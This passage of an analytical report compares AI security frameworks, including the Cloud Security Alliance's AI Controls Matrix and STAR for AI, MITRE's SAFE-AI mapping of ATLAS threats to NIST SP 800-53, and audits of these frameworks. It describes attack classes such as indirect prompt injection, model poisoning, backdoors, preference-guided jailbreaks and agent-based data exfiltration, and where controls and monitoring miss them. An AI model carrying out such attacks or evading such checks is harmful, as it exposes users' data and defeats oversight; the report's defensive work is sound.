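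The choice of scale matters even more. On the Alliance's three-part scale, the 37 fully covered objectives would presumably be "no gap" and nearly everything else a "partial gap". The same judgements that now give SP 800-53 a score of 74.4% would then give a headline figure of 15% of the matrix fully covered. The 74.4% is therefore not comparable with the 7% for NIST's risk framework, which is on a different scale.

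Here too, coverage differs greatly depending on which catalogue you start from. Open Security Architecture also lists the same links starting from SP 800-53, where they reach 144 of more than 1,000 controls, counting enhancements. The links seem to stop at base controls, so this low share isn't evidence of a poor match.

Some of the explanations also don't fit their controls. The one for AIS-13, AI Sandboxing, is about red teaming and penetration tests. The one for AIS-12, on managing source code, is about monitoring a running system, and the one for AIS-15, on telling prompts apart, is about fairness and human oversight. The scores for these objectives may therefore measure something other than the named control. Control numbers can also change between versions. The site lists Input Validation as AIS-08, but in version 1.1 AIS-08 is API Security.

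The estimate may be too low in other places. The site marks SP 800-53 down on A&A-02, Independent Assessments, because the matrix supposedly requires audits for bias and checks on models. In version 1.1, the control only requires independent assessments at least annually according to relevant standards, which an agency using SP 800-53 might already do. The material on models is in the auditing guidelines. NIST's January outline follows the same pattern, with a general requirement and the AI content in the accompanying advice. However, most of the matrix's Model Security controls include models in the requirement itself.

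The estimate still supports the rough conclusion that SP 800-53 has something relevant to nearly every objective, and that encryption, backups and locked doors need little or no change for AI. An agency adopting the matrix would be adding to its existing work, and could spend most of its effort on objectives such as agent boundaries and model signing. It should read those controls itself before relying on anyone's percentage estimate.

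### Supplier questionnaires and STAR for AI

A small company is more likely to use the matrix when buying AI products than to implement all of it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the controls into questions, such as whether the organisation reviews its audit policies annually. The supplier answers each one and can add a justification and evidence. The furniture shop could ask its chatbot supplier to fill in the questionnaire, then read the answers on input filtering and agents before signing.

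Suppliers get many such questionnaires, so the Alliance runs a public register, the STAR Registry, where a supplier can publish one set of answers for everybody. One example is the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), from a company that sells software to insurers. The listing describes the questions as yes-or-no questions that a customer or auditor might ask.

In October 2025 the Alliance launched STAR for AI, an assurance programme built on these answers. Its levels differ mainly in who checks the answers.

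| Level | What the supplier needs | Who checks the answers on the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A completed questionnaire | Nobody outside the company |
| Level 1 with the "Valid-AI-ted" badge | A questionnaire that passes automated validation | Software |
| Level 2, as first offered | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a validated questionnaire | Software, while an accredited body audits the company's management of AI |
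| Level 2, through the newer ISO routes | An ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 audit that extends to the matrix | The certification body |

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened Level 2 on 20 November, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first companies to reach it. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that it has since written rules for certification bodies that assess suppliers against the matrix during an ISO audit. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now describes a route through ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, so suppliers no longer need ISO/IEC 42001 for Level 2. Two suppliers can therefore both have Level 2 when an outside auditor has examined one supplier's controls against the matrix but only the other's management system. A buyer should ask when a supplier reached Level 2 and by which route.

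Even the fullest audit mainly judges how an organisation manages its controls. In the newer routes, auditors score control areas with a maturity model, which the Cloud Security Alliance says measures how effectively organisations implement and manage them. A supplier that runs its input filtering well could score highly on AIS-09 and still miss a new kind of injection, because the control sets no pass rate. To check how well the filtering stops attacks, the shop should ask for the records that MDS-06 requires, which show which attacks the supplier tested, when, and how many got through.

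## SAFE-AI, a mapping from ATLAS threats to NIST controls

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) puts threats and controls side by side in one table, whereas the AI Controls Matrix mostly covers controls. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues wrote the report for MITRE, which publishes ATLAS, and took the controls from NIST SP 800-53. When the report came out in April 2025, NIST had not yet announced its overlay project, so federal agencies had no official guide to applying SP 800-53 to AI.

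SAFE-AI is mainly for assessors, who know SP 800-53 well but may not know how people attack AI systems. They may overlook those attacks if they rely on the usual checks for ordinary software. Kressel and colleagues therefore kept the catalogue and assessment process that agencies already use, and added threats and interview questions specific to AI.

Parts of the report seem to come from work for the IRS, the American tax agency. One row mentions an "IRS gatekeeper" for incoming forms, another covers Google DocumentAI (which reads scanned documents), and an interview question is about federal tax information. Some rows may be less relevant to other organisations.

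### The rows and columns

The table has 40 rows, one for each threat. Each row explains the concern in prose, then lists the numbers of the relevant controls in four columns, one for each element of the system. (SAFE-AI pads these numbers with zeros, so AC-6 appears as AC-06.) The last two columns describe the residual risk and give a related ATLAS identifier.

| System element | What it includes | For the furniture shop |
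|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infrastructure, network, computing and storage | The server and the customer database |
| AI platform | Application software, AI software and operating system | The software that connects the model to the inbox |
| AI model | The program that turns input into output | The rented language model |
| AI data | Data for training and tuning models | Old customer emails, if the shop tuned the model on them |

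The split is useful because one control can require different work in each element. For least privilege, an assessor would ask who can log in to the server, which records the chat software can open, who can change the model, and who can read the training data. Kressel and colleagues require an organisation to address each risk in at least one element, which is why many cells are blank.

The threats in SAFE-AI include attacks, such as prompt injection, weaknesses, such as late software updates, and mishaps, such as a backup that fails. Kressel and colleagues included mishaps because they can have similar consequences to attacks. Since the threats aren't all ATLAS techniques, the ATLAS identifier is a reference for further reading. Two rows also cite ATT&CK.

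### Losing a model and poisoning one

"Loss of models" means that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. Kressel and colleagues consider access control the key defence, especially limits on who can change files. The row lists controls under all four elements.

| System element | Controls | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | AC-03, AC-06, CM-07, SC-37 | Enforcing access rules, least privilege, turning off unneeded functions, and using separate channels for sensitive deliveries |
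| AI platform | AC-03, AC-05, AC-06, AU-02, CM-05 | Access rules and least privilege again, plus dividing duties between people, logging events and restricting who can make changes |
| AI model | The platform's five, plus AU-03, CM-07, SC-24, SI-20 | Also recording enough detail in logs, turning off unneeded functions, failing in a known state, and marking the model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy |
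| AI data | AC-06 | Least privilege |

The related technique is AML.T0031, Erode Model Integrity. According to the residual risk column, access control doesn't deal with insiders, and someone could corrupt a model without anyone noticing. Kressel and colleagues refer the reader to a separate row on insider threats.

These ten controls are a reasonable defence, since an attacker who can't change a model's files will find it hard to destroy them. But the row omits CP-09, System Backup, which a company that had just lost its model would probably want most. CP-09 is in the row on backups, where it applies to all four elements. SI-20, the marking of models, mainly helps with theft rather than loss. Its interview question is how the organisation would find out that someone had taken a model.

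Kressel and colleagues define "model poisoning" broadly, to include changes to a model's code, parameters or training data. They recommend controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording normal performance so that changes stand out. But the only control mapped to the threat is SR-03, Supply Chain Controls and Processes, in the model column. The assessor asks how the organisation tracks who has handled the model on its way from the supplier. This helps against a poisoned model from the internet, but it does little about an employee who tampers with a model that the company trained itself.

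According to the residual risk column, access controls can reduce the danger from insiders but not remove it, and attacks may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring and testing. This is a fair warning, but it assumes that the organisation has access controls, monitoring and testing. The model poisoning row lists none of these, although SP 800-53 includes them. In their interview material for SI-04 (System Monitoring), Kressel and colleagues suggest that an organisation should detect poisoning by comparing a model's answers with a human-checked test set. An assessor who started from the model poisoning row would not find this advice.

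The list therefore seems to be short more because the SAFE-AI row is unfinished than because the catalogue lacks relevant controls. NIST's January outline for its own overlay links model poisoning to least privilege and vulnerability scanning, neither of which is in the SAFE-AI row.

SAFE-AI cites AML.T0020, Poison Training Data, in its rows for model poisoning, data poisoning and AI bias. The model poisoning row has one control and the other two have six each. No control appears in more than one of these rows, so a defender who looked up the technique and stopped at model poisoning would miss 12 of the 13 controls.

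### Prepare, Select and Assess

Federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, a process with seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. It is older than the AI Risk Management Framework and covers information systems in general. SAFE-AI changes three of the steps.

**Prepare.** The step has 18 tasks, and Kressel and colleagues add to four of them. An organisation should:

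- find AI experts to help manage the risks
- reconsider how much AI risk it will accept
- include SAFE-AI in its organisation-wide risk assessment
- check that its common controls, which several systems share, still work for AI

The last task is easy to overlook. The furniture shop may train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails, but that training does not protect a chatbot that reads the emails before they do.

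In the Select step, the organisation uses the table to choose controls, adapt them and assign them to the four elements, and records these decisions in its system security plan. SAFE-AI lists 100 controls as potentially affected by AI, with the NIST baseline for each. By that list, an organisation with the moderate baseline already has 78. Of the other 22, seven are in the high baseline only, including penetration testing. The remaining 15 are in no baseline, including SI-20 and SR-04, which covers where components came from. Most of the work is therefore rereading familiar controls with AI in mind, and Kressel and colleagues say that some descriptions in the plan may need new wording.

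**Assess.** SAFE-AI supplies interview questions and model answers for the controls, sorted by element. All six controls for indirect prompt injection are in the AI platform column. The table paraphrases one question for each control and adds an answer from which an assessor would learn something about the shop's chatbot.

| Control | Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | What stops the chat software from reaching sensitive information? | Its account can open only the record of the customer who wrote |
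| AU-06, Audit Record Review | What does the platform record when someone accesses sensitive information? | Each record opened, with the email that led to it |
| CM-05, Access Restrictions for Change | How does the organisation authorise changes to the chat software? | The name of the person who approves them, and the last three approvals |
| SI-03, Malicious Code Protection | What scans for indirect prompt injections? | The scanner, and which attachments it can't read |
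| SI-04, System Monitoring | How does the system detect injections? | An alert when the chatbot writes to an address that isn't the customer's |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | What checks on input help prevent injections? | The filter, and how many test injections got through |

The official model answers are much weaker, because most are sentences with blanks. The SI-10 answer is essentially that the platform contains certain checks, with a blank for their names, so an assessor could accept any name. Some questions also don't fit their control. AC-07 limits failed logins, but its questions are about simultaneous sessions, idle users and deepfakes instead.

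An interview also depends on what the developer knows, and the developer may wrongly believe that the chatbot can open only one customer's record. SAFE-AI leaves the rest of the assessment process unchanged, so an assessor can still log in with the chatbot's account and try to open another record.

Companies that use an outside AI service usually share responsibility for a control with the supplier. Kressel and colleagues call such shared controls hybrid and ask the organisation to work out which parts it inherits from the supplier. The shop could rely on its supplier to protect the model's files, for example, but would still have to decide what the chatbot can open.

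Kressel and colleagues consider the other four steps largely unaffected, which is doubtful for monitoring and categorisation. Several rows in their own mapping call for testing after the system is in use, which is part of monitoring. They also give a good reason to change categorisation, the step in which an organisation judges how much harm a failure would do. They argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organisation must treat the model itself as sensitive, because an attacker may be able to extract the information by questioning it. If the shop tuned a model on customers' emails, it would need to protect the model as carefully as the emails, because a copy on a poorly protected test computer could leak them.

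### What a link in the table means

SAFE-AI is a crosswalk, like the tables that link OWASP's lists to other frameworks. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for making such tables in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They call the simplest kind a "concept crosswalk", which shows that two entries are related without explaining how. SAFE-AI's row on losing a model lists least privilege and event logging in the same way, although least privilege can prevent the loss and logging mostly helps to explain it afterwards.

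Scarfone and colleagues also describe a richer mapping, which records how one entry supports another. The supporting entry can be an essential part of the other, an example of how to achieve it, or something that must come before it. These labels can't directly link a control to an attack, because a control doesn't help to achieve an attack. A mapper could first turn the threat into a goal, such as keeping customer records private. Limiting the chatbot's access would then be essential to the goal, a particular input filter would be an example of how to achieve it, and listing the chatbot's tools would have to come first.

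They also advise mappers to record their assumptions, including who the mapping is for and how exhaustive it is. SAFE-AI is clear about its audience and purpose. It calls the controls in one cell "particularly relevant", but has no rule for how relevant a control must be to be included. A reader therefore can't tell whether a blank cell means that no control would help, that the useful controls are elsewhere in the table, or that the mappers missed one. For example, the AI data cell is blank in the row on indirect prompt injection, but the interview questions for AI data mention it three times.

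Links between attacks and controls are also many-to-many. One row can have ten controls, and least privilege appears in ten of the 40 rows. The older mapping between SP 800-53 and ATT&CK has more than 6,300 links, according to its project page, *attack control framework mappings*. Jon Baker, research director of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which produced that mapping, says in Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* that such work is "often error prone and difficult to maintain".

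The Center's *Mapping Methodology* relies on an analyst's judgement. The analyst reads an ATT&CK mitigation, then a technique it applies to, then the controls that might prevent the technique, and records the links. For the theft of passwords from an operating system, this produced six controls, including access enforcement and vulnerability scanning. The analyst can only link a control or leave it out.

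Two teams at MITRE made different choices about which controls to consider. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* excludes nine of the catalogue's 20 families. Audit is one of them, because audit controls detect successful attacks and don't prevent them. Of SAFE-AI's 100 controls, 17 come from those nine families, including both logging controls in its row on losing a model. Each choice suits its purpose, since the Center wanted to know what blocks a technique and SAFE-AI prepares people to assess a whole system. Someone who compared the two tables without knowing this might conclude that one was wrong.

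Some of SAFE-AI's links are hard to defend because its own copy of the ATLAS table has closer matches. The row on sensitive data exposure, which covers attackers who obtain private data, cites AML.T0048, External Harms. ATLAS uses the same broad heading for the payment to a fraudster in the Copilot case. A closer match is AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage, which the row on metadata exposure cites. The link to External Harms has some basis, since a leak does harm people outside the system, but a defender who follows it will read about the damage an attack can do and not about how attackers get data out of a model. Similarly, the row on denial of service cites Cost Harvesting, although the ATLAS table includes Denial of ML Service.

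### Coverage and effectiveness

Coverage is the share of one list's entries that have at least one counterpart in another list. All 40 rows in SAFE-AI contain at least one control, so SP 800-53 covers 100% of SAFE-AI's threats. That figure includes model poisoning, whose row has a single supply chain control and a warning that attacks may go undetected.

Counting the controls in a row doesn't help much in judging how much risk remains. The row on power supply attacks has just one, PE-11 (Emergency Power), and Kressel and colleagues expect little residual risk there if the organisation plans properly. The row on backdoors and malware has 14 controls for the environment alone, yet they still warn of entry points hidden in outside software. A backup generator handles most power problems, but nobody has a list of everything an attacker could do to a model.

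Coverage in the other direction is lower. SAFE-AI's copy of the ATLAS table contains 52 techniques, and the 40 rows cite 25 of them, or 48%. This figure probably understates the coverage. For instance, no row cites LLM Jailbreak, but the row on direct prompt injection describes an attacker bypassing a model's safeguards, which is much the same thing.

A published table can't measure whether a control works as intended, because that depends on the organisation. For example, two organisations that claim least privilege for their chatbots would get the same tick in a crosswalk, even if one chatbot can open a single record and the other can open every record.

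A mapper can at least estimate how much protection a control could offer. For cloud products, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Methodology Overview* includes a step that scores the type of protection against each technique. These scores help buyers compare products, though a good product may still protect nothing if it is badly configured.

The difference matters more when software starts to use crosswalks automatically. Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, built a prototype that reads a description of a system, finds known flaws in its components, links the flaws to ATT&CK techniques, and recommends SP 800-53 controls. They tried it on an invented hospital gateway with nine components and 199 known flaws. The score for a technique and a control is

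score = 0.72 × crosswalk + 0.28 × text similarity

where the crosswalk value is 1 if the Center's table links the two and 0 if it doesn't. The program then multiplies a version of the score by the severity of the flaw to set the control's priority.

The calculation doesn't measure whether a control works. Access enforcement could top the list because a flaw is severe, even in a hospital whose access rules are already excellent, or so badly kept that nobody follows them. Radaideh and Khreis also report perfect precision when the program looks up techniques in the crosswalk, but they use the crosswalk as the correct answer, so this only shows that the program can read the table. They sensibly insist that analysts review the results.

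### How the mapping has aged

SAFE-AI's ATLAS table has 14 tactics. It lacks Lateral Movement and Command and Control, which are among the 16 in the July 2026 data file. MITRE dates Command and Control to April 2024, a year before SAFE-AI came out, so MITRE may have drafted that tactic well before publishing it. The table has 52 techniques, while ATLAS had 101 in May 2026.

Most of the techniques about AI agents came after SAFE-AI, but it has rows on excessive agency, insecure plugins and automated office software. The next table compares some newer techniques with the closest SAFE-AI rows.

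| Newer ATLAS technique | Closest SAFE-AI row | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency | Fairly well, if the reader combines the rows to control both where data can go and what the agent can do |
| Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Supply chain, AI tools and platforms | Well, because the row covers unvetted changes, which is how the false Postmark connector turned malicious |
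| Escape to Host | Insecure plugin design | Well, because SC-39 keeps running programs apart and the questions ask about plugins |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Faulty authentication and authorisation settings | Partly, because the row is about weak settings and doesn't mention passwords stored in an agent's own configuration |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | Indirect prompt injection | Partly, because the same controls apply but no question asks which events can start the agent |
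| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Activation Triggers | Publicly available product or service | Poorly, because the row is about learning how a model works |

An agent's memory is also difficult to place in SAFE-AI, which defines AI data as data for training and tuning, whereas memory consists of notes from earlier conversations. The row on data poisoning mentions data for "other operations", so an assessor could include memory there, but one in a hurry might overlook it.

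The controls in SAFE-AI are less out of date than the threats, since limiting an agent's permissions is still good advice. The outdated ATLAS table is more of a problem for choosing which attacks to test, because a red team that took its list from SAFE-AI would miss the discovery steps that now precede many attacks on agents.

An identifier can also stay the same while its meaning changes. The row on insecure plugins cites AML.T0053 as LLM Plugin Compromise, which MITRE later renamed AI Agent Tool Invocation. The row is mostly about plugins with design flaws, but the newer name also fits an attacker who makes a sound tool do something harmful, such as emailing customer records. The link still works, but it leads to a page with a wider subject.

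*The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (Bergeron, 2024) gives an idea of how fast a mapping goes out of date. Bergeron leads the mapping work at the Center, which had linked Amazon's cloud security products to version 9 of ATT&CK. When her team updated the links to version 16 more than three years later, MITRE had added 107 techniques and modified 480. The modified techniques are more trouble, because someone has to reread every link to them. The Center planned to release a refreshed mapping every six weeks, with help from banks, a hospital group and Microsoft.

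SAFE-AI doesn't seem to have had any such upkeep, and no later edition has appeared. The similarly named Secure AI project, which Cunningham and Dotter describe, expands ATLAS and isn't a new version of SAFE-AI. The project has helped build the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, an interactive tool for searching the links between entries, which could make SAFE-AI easier to revise. The Center's mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix, which MITRE (2026) announced in January, doesn't replace SAFE-AI either, because it maps to ATT&CK.

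An organisation can update the table for its own system without redoing all 40 rows. The furniture shop doesn't train models, so it could skip most of the training rows and start with the agent techniques that MITRE has added since April 2025. For each one, it would look for a row that fits, record which version of ATLAS it used, and note where no control seems to help. It should also add the missing backup control.

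## Audits of the frameworks against attacks and recorded incidents

A single careful reader can find a gap like the backup control missing from one SAFE-AI row. Researchers have also searched for gaps more systematically, by reading a framework line by line or by comparing it with attacks and incidents recorded elsewhere. Finding out whether a framework prevents any harm is much harder, and some of the published percentages can be misread as an answer to that question.

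### A line-by-line audit of three governance documents

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, audited three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's data rights, and ALTAI is mostly about ethics. None of the three is an attacker taxonomy or a security control catalogue, but Madhavan and colleagues chose them because many organisations use them as security guides. The paper accepts that the documents may serve their original purposes well.

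Five researchers from outside the author team read the documents and noted every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They dropped passages on which they couldn't agree. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Four outside experts then checked a selection of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones. They kept a concern only if three of them accepted it, and they rejected 12.

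The audit found 136 concerns, which the researchers sorted by root cause.

| Root cause | Example | NIST | ICO | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | NIST gives no clear process for retiring outside components | 32 | 9 | 19 |
| Ambiguous specification | NIST refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Data vulnerability | The ICO suggests mapping where data flows but doesn't require it | 16 | 11 | 4 |
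| Unenforceable control | NIST asks for "regular tracking" without a frequency or method | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 78 | 30 | 28 |

These examples are the most useful part of the study. The NIST framework's phrase "acceptable limits" doesn't require an organisation to specify a limit, so a furniture shop could adopt the whole framework and never write down how many customer records its chatbot may open. SP 800-53 also leaves many details open, but as blanks that the organisation must fill in. The experts' remedies were largely ordinary security controls already in SP 800-53, such as encryption, access restrictions and monitoring. A company that uses a governance document for security therefore also needs a control catalogue.

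Some of the judgements depended on the reader. The researchers considered the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer unenforceable until the experts pointed out that a written record of each consultation would make it enforceable. Vague wording also occurs outside AI frameworks. Stevens and colleagues, whose earlier study is the source of the audit method, found 148 issues in three general digital security standards.

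### The four metrics

Madhavan and colleagues calculated a risk score for each concern by multiplying its probability (from 1 for unlikely to 5 for frequent) by its severity (from 1 for negligible to 4 for catastrophic). A likely and critical concern scores 4 × 3 = 12, out of a maximum of 20. They built four metrics from these scores and ratings.

| Metric | Formula | What it is meant to measure |
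|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index (RSI) | Sum of risk scores ÷ number of concerns | How severe the concerns are on average |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score (RCVS) | Sum of risk scores for one root cause ÷ sum of all risk scores | How much one root cause contributes |
| Attack Vector Potential Index (AVPI) | For each root cause, its share of concerns × its RCVS, then add the results | Exposure to attack |
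| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage (CSGP) | Concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100 | Serious risks left unaddressed |

They published these results:

| | NIST | ICO | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSI | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Average RCVS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| AVPI | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| CSGP | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

The AVPI is the easiest to work through. ALTAI has 28 concerns, of which 19, 5 and 4 belong to its three root causes, so the shares are 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. Suppose that every concern had the same risk score. Each root cause's share of the risk would then equal its share of the concerns:

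AVPI = (0.68 × 0.68) + (0.18 × 0.18) + (0.14 × 0.14) = 0.51

This matches the published figure exactly, and the same shortcut gives the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO. The index therefore depends almost entirely on how unevenly the concerns are spread over the categories. Economists use much the same sum to measure market concentration. A document with one trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, because all its concerns would have the same root cause. ALTAI's 0.51 shows that most of its problems are of one kind, but it isn't evidence that an organisation using ALTAI is easier to attack.

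A document's average RCVS is always 1 divided by its number of root causes, because the scores are shares of a whole and add up to 1. ALTAI averages 0.33 because it has three root causes, and the other two documents average 0.25 because they have four. Madhavan and colleagues read the 0.33 as a sign of badly defined processes, but any document with three root causes would get the same average.

The discussion in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* also gives ALTAI an AVPI of 4.23 and an RCVS of 8.50, although neither metric can exceed 1 under the formulas. These figures are presumably left over from an earlier version of the metrics.

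### What "unaddressed" means

Madhavan and colleagues report in their abstract that NIST fails to address 69.23% of identified risks. This is the share of the auditors' concerns that they rated high or extremely high, although a reader would naturally take it as the share of a full list of AI risks. The formula counts every such concern as unaddressed, and the method has no step for checking whether another passage, or another document that NIST expects people to use, deals with it.

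Under this formula, if the auditors had also noted 78 trivial complaints about the NIST framework, its gap would have halved, although the text would be just as vague. The abstract describes the ICO's 80% as the share of its high-risk concerns that remain unresolved, but the formula counts every high-risk concern as unresolved, so that share would always be 100%.

The percentages don't match the published risk ratings either. The text rates 49 of NIST's 78 concerns as high or extremely high (63%), along with 19 of the ICO's 30 (63%) and 17 of ALTAI's 28 (61%). (One table swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI, but the detailed sections and the later results agree on which is which.) One likely reason for the mismatch is that the written rule rates likely but only moderately severe concerns as high, while the risk grid rates them as medium. If there were five such concerns in the NIST framework,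 five in the ICO toolkit and four in ALTAI, the published percentages would follow exactly. The discussion gives a different figure for NIST, 56.41%. On the published ratings, the three documents are nearly equal, and the ranking that puts the ICO toolkit last mostly disappears.

The audit illustrates the concerns with real incidents, but these can't show that a framework failed. The examples for NIST include the Anthem data breach of 2015, the Cloudbleed leak of 2017 and the theft of Clearview AI's client list in 2020, which all happened before NIST published its framework in January 2023. Even in later incidents, the victim might not have used the framework.

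To measure what a framework leaves unaddressed, a researcher would need to take a list of threats from another source and check whether anything in the framework reduces each one, much as SAFE-AI does with SP 800-53.

### Threats missing from ATLAS

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, compared ATLAS with outside sources. They assembled 93 attack scenarios: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported AI failures and misuse) and 55 from research literature. For the literature, they randomly sampled 300 of the 4,820 articles they found and had AI agents extract attackers' methods, vulnerabilities and the stages of a model's life that each attack affects. They also searched for known flaws in machine-learning software. They report 854 software projects, but the selection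 they describe leaves 845: 834 from GitHub and 11 from a Python database.

In their abstract, Foundjem and colleagues report several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including model extraction from commercial language models and the leaking of private data memorised from training text. A newer threat is preference-guided optimisation, in which an attacker uses the model's own judgements about which of two inputs is better to improve a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards. The researchers warn that larger and better-calibrated models may be more vulnerable to this attack because it relies on the quality of their judgements.

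The claim that ATLAS lacked these threats is too strong. The version Foundjem and colleagues used had as many tactics and techniques as the copy in SAFE-AI, which already contains LLM Data Leakage and LLM Jailbreak. ATLAS also covered model theft, since one of its early case studies describes researchers copying ProofPoint's email filter. Foundjem and colleagues assign a model extraction attack to an ATLAS technique, though the number they print, EXF-T1041, isn't in ATLAS's format. ATLAS seems instead to have lacked detail, such as an entry for attacks that use a model's preferences against it.

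ATLAS had also grown by the time the study appeared, but MITRE's best-known additions concern agents and the supply chain, so preference-guided attacks probably still fall under the general category of jailbreaks. A red team could reasonably treat these attacks as a reason to test more than one kind of jailbreak, but not as evidence that ATLAS omits jailbreaks.

Of the 12 cases from the AI Incident Database, seven are attempts to fool AI systems, including stickers on a road that confused a Tesla and a prompt injection that made Bing Chat reveal its instructions. Four are about technology used against people, such as criminals who cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million. The last is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund. It involved a flaw in ordinary code and no AI model, so a list of attacks on AI systems is right to leave it out.

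The software search gives a clearer result. TensorFlow, OpenCV, Notebook and NumPy had the most known vulnerabilities, and the most common types were denial of service, poor input checks and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past its allotted memory. These are familiar problems with established remedies, such as regular scanning and prompt updates. They belong in SP 800-53 more than in a list of AI-specific attacks, and a company that prepared only for AI-specific attacks would neglect them.

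### Incidents without an attacker

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 53 threats into nine domains, such as poisoning, privacy, bias and supply chain. Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 cases reported in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025.

| Domain | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
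| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

Unreliable outputs are false or illogical answers that nobody provoked. If the furniture shop's chatbot promises a wardrobe for Tuesday when no delivery is booked, the customer may take a day off work for nothing. ATLAS has little to offer here because there is no attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix and the OWASP list both cover false answers, which also ranked near the top of OWASP's separate incident record. Two collections with different sources therefore suggest that false answers deserve attention, whatever their exact share.

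The 61% for misuse is harder to interpret because Huwyler's misuse domain combines deepfakes, disinformation and the unauthorised use of AI by staff with prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attacks on models and are in ATLAS. Huwyler gives only the domain's total of 81 incidents, without a breakdown. The share of all incidents plainly outside a list of attacks on models could therefore be anywhere from 27%, if all 81 were prompt injections or jailbreaks, to 88%, if none were. The share is probably nearer 88%, because deepfakes and disinformation are common subjects of news reports, but the published counts can't confirm this.

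The database also affects the result because, as Foundjem and colleagues note, it draws on reports from news organisations such as the BBC and CNN. These are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a shop that lost fifty addresses through its chatbot, which may tell only its customers. Huwyler similarly notes that companies often discover bias and drift (the decline of a model as the world changes) internally and don't publish what they find.

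Huwyler reports that the taxonomy could classify all 133 cases. This isn't surprising with nine broad domains, and a single-author paper can't show whether a second person would have sorted the cases the same way. The methods section contradicts the results by describing the sample as covering 2019 to 2025 and dominated by unreliable outputs and biases. The dated counts in the results are probably more reliable.

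The finding is still useful to a company choosing between frameworks, because a team that works only from ATLAS will prepare for theft and sabotage but may overlook ordinary errors by the system. A shop can limit the harm from such errors with controls that have nothing to do with attackers, such as making the chatbot take delivery dates from the booking system and having a clerk confirm anything unusual.

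### Checking whether an organisation complies

A written control helps only if somebody carries it out, and outsiders often can't tell whether anyone does. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in an agenda for the field, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked better protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Specialist authors then wrote the detailed analysis, so the following argument is theirs and not a finding from the interviews.

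Some argue that standards have multiplied but that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. Many attacks specific to AI have no reliable test yet, so an auditor may have no test to run. And when audits don't test real results, companies learn to raise their scores without improving their defences.

The argument applies to some controls much more than to others. Testing what the shop's chatbot account can open takes a few minutes and gives a clear answer, but no equally simple test can show that a rented model has no hidden backdoor. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge this and would rather auditors admit what they can't yet measure than pretend to measure it.

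Gekker and colleagues suggest testing AI companies continuously, much as American nuclear regulators keep at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. They also point to the accounting rules that stop auditors from selling consulting to the clients they audit. Both ideas make sense for a company whose model a foreign government might try to steal. A furniture shop would benefit more from a short list of tests that AI suppliers must run and publish.

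The paper discloses conflicts of interest. Three of its authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessment and auditing, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The disclosure lists assessment protocols among the recommendations that could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND, the research organisation where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check for signs that these interests had influenced the paper.

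The rankings call for caution, since people who sell audits are likely to think more audits are needed. The claim that compliance is hard to verify has better support, because the half-blank model answers in MITRE's SAFE-AI point to the same problem and MITRE doesn't sell audits.

### Whether frameworks reduce incidents

The designs differ in what they start from, and this largely decides what they can show.

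| Design | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Close reading of a framework, as by Madhavan and colleagues | Where the wording is too vague to follow or check | How many threats the framework misses |
| Search of outside sources for attacks, as by Foundjem and colleagues | Which attacks a list may lack at a given date | How often those attacks happen |
| Sorting of reported incidents, as by Huwyler | Which kinds of harm reach the public record | How common each kind is, or what would have prevented it |
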